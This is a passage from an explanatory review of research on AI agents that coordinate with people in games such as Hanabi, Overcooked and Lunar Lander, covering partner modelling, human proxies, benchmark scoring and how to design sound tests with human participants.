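Both agents outscored the human experts on average, but the new agent's 2.6-point lead could be due to chance. Its average and the experts' average each have a standard error of more than 1.2 points. If we treat the averages as independent, the lead is only about 1.4 times its own standard error. A team that loses all its lives scores 0, so a few zeros can change an average a lot.

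The difference between the two agents was also not significant. Most of it came from the two newcomers, and the plain best response scored slightly higher with beginners and intermediate players. Experts did best with other experts, whose conventions they were likely to share.

In a further experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 a point. The new agent averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and the plain best response averaged 21.21 over 111. The new agent reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of its games, compared with 23% for the plain best response. Neither difference met the usual standard for statistical significance, though both came close (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). No experiment tested the three steps separately with people, so we don't know which of them helped.

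Human data seems to matter more in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Hu and colleagues report that methods without human data score around 16 with a slightly stronger clone, compared with about 23 for their two agents. They consider the comparison unfair, and the test does favour agents that learned from the same kind of games as the clone. Still, the 7-point gap is large, and there is good reason to expect one, because a Hanabi player can't see what a partner means by a hint the way an Overcooked player can see which way a partner is walking.

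### Working out a partner's strategy during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that works out during the game what kind of person it is playing with, which a clone trained on many people doesn't reveal. The researchers recorded games between varied artificial agents and trained a network to summarise each stretch of play in a few numbers. They grouped similar summaries into types, then trained the main agent with simulated partners of each type, telling it each partner's type.

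The agent doesn't know a new partner's type, so it keeps a weight for each possible type. At every step, it uses each type to predict the partner's next action. It gives more weight to the types that predict well, and acts as it learned to act with the type that has the highest weight.

Suppose there are only two types. An onion-fetcher heads for the onions 80% of the time and for the plates 20% of the time, and a server does the reverse. If the weights start equal and the partner heads for the onions three times in a row, the simplest version of this rule makes the onion-fetcher 64 times as likely as the server. After ten such trips, the ratio is over a million to one. If the partner then changes roles, the agent has to see 11 trips to the plates before it rates the server as more likely.

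The agent therefore uses a rule called fixed share, which takes a small part of the total weight after each step and divides it equally among the types. If that part is 10%, no type's weight in the example falls below 5%, and the agent changes its guess after two trips to the plates. In a test where the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, a version without fixed share failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

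The human study had 119 online participants. Each played a four-minute round with each of three agents in one of three kitchens. The kitchens were harder versions of the usual ones, with two recipes and time limits on orders. The adaptive agent scored significantly higher than an ordinary best response to a population and higher than an agent that had trained with generated partners but didn't identify types. People also rated it above the ordinary best response for trust and how smoothly the team worked.

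This agent was trained without human data and learned about each person from that person's moves. But it can only choose among the types in its artificial population. If a beginner's habits match none of them, it will respond to the nearest type, which may be too different from the beginner for the response to work well.

### Asking a language model about the partner

A language model can describe a partner in words instead of choosing from learned types. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses two models to run an Overcooked agent. The larger model, GPT-4o, reads a description of the person's recent actions. It first infers what the person knows about the recipes and orders, then their style (for example, whether they prefer to prepare ingredients or finish whole orders alone), and finally what they intend to do next. A smaller, faster model uses these conclusions to choose the agent's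 next task.

In one experiment, a human player using a fixed strategy played with each version of the agent five times on each of three maps. The full agent averaged 121, 101 and 104 points. Without the partner model, it averaged 44, 23 and 9, and it often blocked the way or let food burn. An earlier LLM agent averaged 99, 60 and 87.

Thirty people then played in their own way with the full agent and three others. The full agent had the highest average score on every map. People rated it just above 4 out of 5, compared with about 2 for the version without the partner model.

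The large drop is hard to interpret because GPT-4o is used only in the partner model. Removing the partner model leaves only the small model, which may also be worse at running a kitchen. Removing only the inference about knowledge, style or intention also lowered scores, which is better evidence that modelling the person helps. In their earlier workspace experiment, Zhang and colleagues found no significant improvement from giving an LLM agent a theory of mind, so the benefit probably depends on the task and on how the agent uses its conclusions.

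### Partners with human limits

Researchers can also build facts about people into artificial partners without recording anyone playing the game. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) does this for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the spacecraft alone.

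The artificial partners see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, and their button presses take effect another 60 to 80 milliseconds after that. They need a short recovery time after each new action, and they don't detect small changes in speed or tilt. The ranges come from laboratory measurements of people. Each partner gets its own combination of limits and is trained to play as well as it can within them, so it learns the task but still reacts slowly.

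To check the resemblance, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people play alone and compared 22 features of their play with those of artificial players. On a measure where 0 means identical groups, the limited players differed from people by 4.12 and players without the limits by 7.41. Two random halves of the human group typically differed by 1.19. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the limited players 1.62 times and the unlimited ones 6.12 times. Among the remaining differences, people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the limited players took 131.

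The researchers then trained agents to control the main engine alongside these limited partners. With unfamiliar artificial partners, these agents did about as well as those trained by Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training. They were the only agents whose scores did not fall when they played with partners produced by other methods. But the limited partners were the hardest for every agent to play with, so agents trained with them were likely to find the others easier.

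No person has yet played with these agents in a formal test. Simmons and colleagues plan a study in which 100 people will play alone and with all four kinds of agent. The study will show whether scores with artificial partners rank the agents in the same order as scores with people.

### Human mistakes and missing people

Data about people includes their mistakes. A partner model should reproduce these mistakes so that the agent can allow for them, but the agent should not make them itself. In the two-action example, an agent with λ = 1 still chooses the worse action 77% of the time because people tend to choose it.

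How often people do something doesn't show whether it is a useful convention or a shared mistake. If 90% of cooks walk clockwise, an agent should usually do the same because others expect it, but if 90% forget to use the second pot, copying them only wastes time. Search can distinguish the two cases by predicting how the partner would respond, but that prediction comes from the partner model. Where the model is unreliable, so are the estimated values, and staying closer to human play is safer.

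Averaging over people creates another problem. If half the recorded cooks always go clockwise and half always go anticlockwise, a simple clone may choose either direction each time it sets off. This matches the average of the data, but neither group behaves that way. An agent that practises with the clone won't learn that a person who went clockwise last time will probably do so again.

The recordings also leave some people out. Carroll and colleagues discarded the weakest pairs, so an agent trained with their clones could learn little about playing with struggling beginners. The Hanabi games came from one website where few experts play, which may be why experts scored lower with the agents than with each other. An agent fitted to a particular sample can do worse with other people. The plain best response averaged 23.19 with its clone but 16.73 with the 56 testers.

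Most of these recordings show people playing with people. People may behave differently when their partner is an AI system, as drivers do around Waymos. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people as they play with the current agent and retraining the human model on the new games. But each round of retraining changes the agent, and people will then adapt to the new version.

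## How can one test whether an AI system works well with people?

Recordings of human play can supply test partners as well as training partners. Researchers test agents with four kinds of partner, and a good score with any of them can be misleading.

| Test partner | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|
| A copy of the agent (self-play) | Private habits that only a copy shares |
| A separately trained agent (cross-play) | Habits that AI agents share but people don't |
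| A human proxy | Gaps in what the program learned, and people missing from its data |
| Real people | Problems that take longer than a session to appear, or that affect other kinds of people |

An AI agent's average score can vary widely with the type of partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) report in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* that an Other-Play agent in Hanabi averaged 23.9 with a copy of itself, 23.0 with separately trained Other-Play agents and 16.4 with other kinds of AI agent. A different version of Other-Play averaged 13.9 with human proxies. This last drop is partly due to scoring, because the proxy test counted a lost game as 0 and the other tests apparently did not, since even an agent that moved at random averaged above 1 in them.

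### A test partner built from 147,621 games

The proxy result comes from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a public test that Dizdarević and colleagues set up in 2025. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website whose community publishes and teaches a large set of Hanabi conventions. They used these games to build four proxies, two for each number of players.

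The researchers began with behavioural cloning, but the clones coped badly with unfamiliar situations. When copies of a clone played together, the two-player clones lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. The researchers then trained each clone further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. The resulting proxies each lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4% of games.

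The penalty kept the proxies close to human play. In a separate experiment, an agent trained without the penalty did well with copies of itself but badly with the clone it had started from. The agent matched human moves 33% of the time, compared with 67% for the clone. A self-play test alone would have ranked the agent above the clone.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies' likeness to people in four ways:

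- They paired the proxies with clones, to see whether the two still shared conventions. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 with copies of itself but 18.9 with two proxies.
- They tested the proxies on human games left out of training. The two-player proxies' first choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. The person's move was among their top four choices 95% of the time.
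- They compared habits. When a hint was possible, people in two-player games gave one 47% of the time, and the proxies did so 45% and 48% of the time.
- They went through one game move by move and judged that 88% of the moves followed the community's conventions.

These checks show that the proxies make much the same moves as the people in the recordings, but not that a person could play with a proxy as easily as with another person. The clones in the first check learned from the same games as the proxies, and a single annotated game is a small sample. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real validation would be live play with people, which they leave to future work.

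The organizers keep the proxies on their own server. If the proxies were public, a team could train an agent directly with them, and the agent might learn their quirks instead of how to work with people. Entrants can download only 3,079 games, a limit also meant to encourage methods that need little human data. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games for each number of players.

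### How to read the scores

The table gives the two-player results. Prediction error comes from an optional second test on unseen human games. The error is low when an agent assigns high probability to the moves people made.

| Agent | Mean score | Median score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 |
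| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 |
| Clone refined by self-play | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning came first without any human data, but the agents that did use human data had learned from only 1,000 games. A best response to a clone of the full collection averaged 22.59. The refined clone used the same method as the proxies and scored ten points less, so too little data was probably the main problem for these methods. Some of the rankings may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained Fictitious Co-Play and plain self-play only once each.

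Means and medians differ because losing the third life reduces the score to zero. An agent that scored 20 in 70% of its games and 0 in the rest would have a mean of 14 and a median of 20. Other-Play's results look similar, which suggests it often worked well with the proxies and otherwise failed completely. Fictitious Co-Play had the same mean but a lower median, so its typical game was worse. The share of lost games would show this difference more clearly than either average.

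The clone had the lowest prediction error apart from the proxies, but also the lowest score. In the prediction test, the software shows the agent the real game up to each move, so a mistake doesn't affect what comes next. In play, a mistake can lead to a situation missing from the recordings, where the clone is more likely to make another mistake. A typical two-player game lasts about 65 moves, so a team that wrongly plays a card once every 20 moves will lose all three lives more often than not.

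The best response, by contrast, scored well but predicted poorly. This can happen because the prediction test also penalises harmless differences. If two hints would be equally useful, an agent that always gives the first will predict badly whenever a person gives the second.

### Language models in Hanabi

DeepSeek-R1's scores date from early 2025 and come from 100 games instead of 1,000. The model had no special training for Hanabi. Describing the community's conventions in the prompt nearly doubled its mean score, but it still scored 0 in at least half its games, so the others must have averaged about 20 or more. With three players it averaged 14.4 without the conventions and 14.6 with them, ahead of every other entrant. Its lead over the next agent was at most 0.6 points, which could easily be chance, and there was no three-player version of off-belief learning to compare it with.

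Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while the researchers estimate that experienced people score 18 to 23. These scores include cards played before a team lost its last life, so they can't be compared with the challenge's scores. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in the researchers' two-player games, and they note that it had scored 6 on another benchmark, SPIN-Bench.

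The models also depended on help that a human player wouldn't have. In the main tests, the prompt told each model what every player knew about their own cards. When four of the best models had to keep track of this in their own notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower.

In a small cross-play test, Ramesh and colleagues added one copy of Grok 3 Mini to teams of the weaker o4-mini. The mixed teams scored about 1.7 points more than teams of o4-mini alone, but less than teams of Grok 3 Mini alone. The result is encouraging because self-play agents often do much worse with an unfamiliar partner than either agent would with a copy of itself, though the test involved only one pair of models.

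Newer models have replaced all of these. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* also uses Hanabi, but its partners are again language models. Neither work measures how well a current model would play with a person.

### What the proxies may have missed

Less common conventions also matter. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, looked for conventions by comparing how often played cards fail with the chance of failure calculated only from the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. If people fail much less often than the calculation predicts, they are probably getting additional information from their partners' choices.

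One such convention is the finesse. A player hints at one card, and the partner takes this as a request to play a different card, whose position in the hand is set by the community's rules. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, these cards had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed. Off-belief learning agents almost never make this play. Clones of human players reproduce the conventions that people share with those agents, but not the indirect hints.

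If the challenge's private proxies no longer use finesses either, an agent will get no credit in the test for understanding them. The test will also favour off-belief learning, whose agents don't use finesses. This possible bias in the rankings has not been demonstrated.

The proxies also represent a particular group of players. The two-player games they were trained on averaged 23.1 points, and none scored 0, while a recent sample of 425 completed games from the same website averaged 18.5, with lost games counted as 0. An agent that does well with the proxies has therefore shown that it can work with players from successful games who use taught conventions, which is weak evidence of how it would do with beginners.

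Partly trained self-play agents are not a good substitute for human beginners. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) compared self-play agents with people in Overcooked and found that the agents learned in a different pattern, and that partly trained ones behaved very differently from less skilled people. A good score with partly trained partners therefore shows that an agent can cope with unskilled AI partners, but not that it works well with human beginners.

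### What tests with people can miss

Live tests avoid the problem of imitation, but most cover a narrow range of tasks. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) still used the five Overcooked kitchens from 2019. Many human tests use only two. For example, the 40 people in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) played in Counter Circuit and a kitchen with two possible dishes. Choosing difficult kitchens is sensible when sessions are expensive, but after years of work on the same few, it's hard to tell whether a method is better in general or only in those kitchens.

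Sessions are also short. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, each person played one 200-step game with each agent, which would last about 40 seconds at the speed reported in *CooT* (2025). A game that short can test how well a person and an agent play when they first meet, but it leaves little time for them to form a convention. In the *CooT* experiment, the 36 participants played eight games (about five minutes) with each agent so that the agent could adapt.

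In longer sessions, an average score can hide how performance changes from game to game. Suppose one agent scores 100 in each of eight games, while another starts at 60 and improves steadily to 140. Their averages are equal, but the first is the better partner for a stranger and the second for a regular colleague. A rising score also doesn't show whether the person or the agent adapted. Researchers could find out by pairing the same person with a copy of the agent that has no memory of the earlier games. If the score stays high, the person did most of the learning.

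Proxies can't replace this part of a live test, because the challenge's proxies start each new game with no memory of the last. They do take the whole current game into account, including a partner's odd moves.

The choice of participants and scoring rule can also change the result. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), which had people play a cooking game with a language-model agent in real time, dropped three of 71 participants because of missing data or passive play, though real users are sometimes passive too. *The Convention Gap* reanalysed 2,040 Hanabi games between 228 people and three older AI agents, and two of the people made 53% of the human plays. When lost games were scored as 0, the human-AI teams averaged 7.2, compared with 10.7 for a set of AI pairs. When all successfully played cards counted, even in lost games, the human-AI teams averaged 12.1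 and the AI pairs 11.7.

The comparison of expected and actual failures can show more about a partner than either score. The table covers the cards that people played.

| Partner | Expected failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| AI that plans its hints and interprets the person's | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| AI that only plans its hints | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| AI that gives informative hints without planning | 40.6% | 34.4% |

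People took similar literal risks with all three AI agents, but they failed more than twice as often with the third as with the first. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same people with different agents, so it can't be explained by weaker players being paired with the third agent. The human pairs came from hanab.live and were probably more experienced, so their results aren't a fair target for pairs of a person and an AI agent.

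### Do people prefer the partner that scores more?

Siu and colleagues found that people's ratings of an AI teammate were only slightly related to the team's score. They had 241 people play four Hanabi games with one AI agent and four with another, without telling them which agents they were. After each set, participants rated the teamwork, how well they and the agent understood each other, and how far they trusted and could predict it. The correlation between these ratings and the team's score was 0.35. Excluding an agent that moved at random, it was 0.20, which means the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

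An agent's score with separately trained agents of its own kind predicted the ratings slightly better than the team's score did, with a correlation of 0.23, though this figure excludes all the agents with hand-written rules. An agent's score with other kinds of AI predicted the ratings poorly. Without the random agent, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Other-Play and a related method scored highest on this measure but had low ratings. Off-belief learning agents were among the highest rated.

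Visible mistakes seem to matter a lot. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a card played by the AI, 43% concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Agents that more often discarded a card known to be playable also had lower ratings. But any link between an agent's habits and its ratings is based on only eight agents, however many people took part.

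Score and preference also conflicted in the Overcooked experiment by Jha and colleagues, where people scored higher with E3T but preferred the agents trained in varied kitchens, which bumped into them less. Participants are paid to finish the session, but someone at work can stop using a system that keeps getting in the way. A small loss in score may therefore be worth accepting in a workplace system if people prefer working with it.

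Researchers ask about these experiences in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. Kang and colleagues asked participants if they agreed with one statement about coordinating well as a team. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked separately whether the agent adapted, was consistent, seemed human-like, got in the way or was frustrating. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires and tests them with 409 people in three studies. These questionnaires could give later experiments a common measure.

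### What a sound test would include

Cheap tests can rule out poor agents before people take part, but the final comparison needs people. A sound test of a new agent would:

- train the agent several times and draw from all the versions, so that one lucky run can't decide the result
- use proxies that the developers can't train with, and register the comparison in advance
- include at least one task that played no part in developing the agent
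- recruit both beginners and experienced people, and have them also play with another person, a plain self-play agent and the strongest existing agent
- hide which agent is which and vary the order
- run several games with each partner and report the first separately from the later ones
- publish lost games, collisions and people's ratings alongside the average score, with results both before and after any exclusions.

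The proxies themselves need to be tested. Researchers could have the same set of agents play with the proxies and with people, then check whether the agents rank in the same order in both cases. Existing results hint that they might, since off-belief learning did better than Other-Play both in scores with the proxies and in people's ratings. But this evidence covers only one pair of methods, and the two comparisons used different versions of them and different measures.
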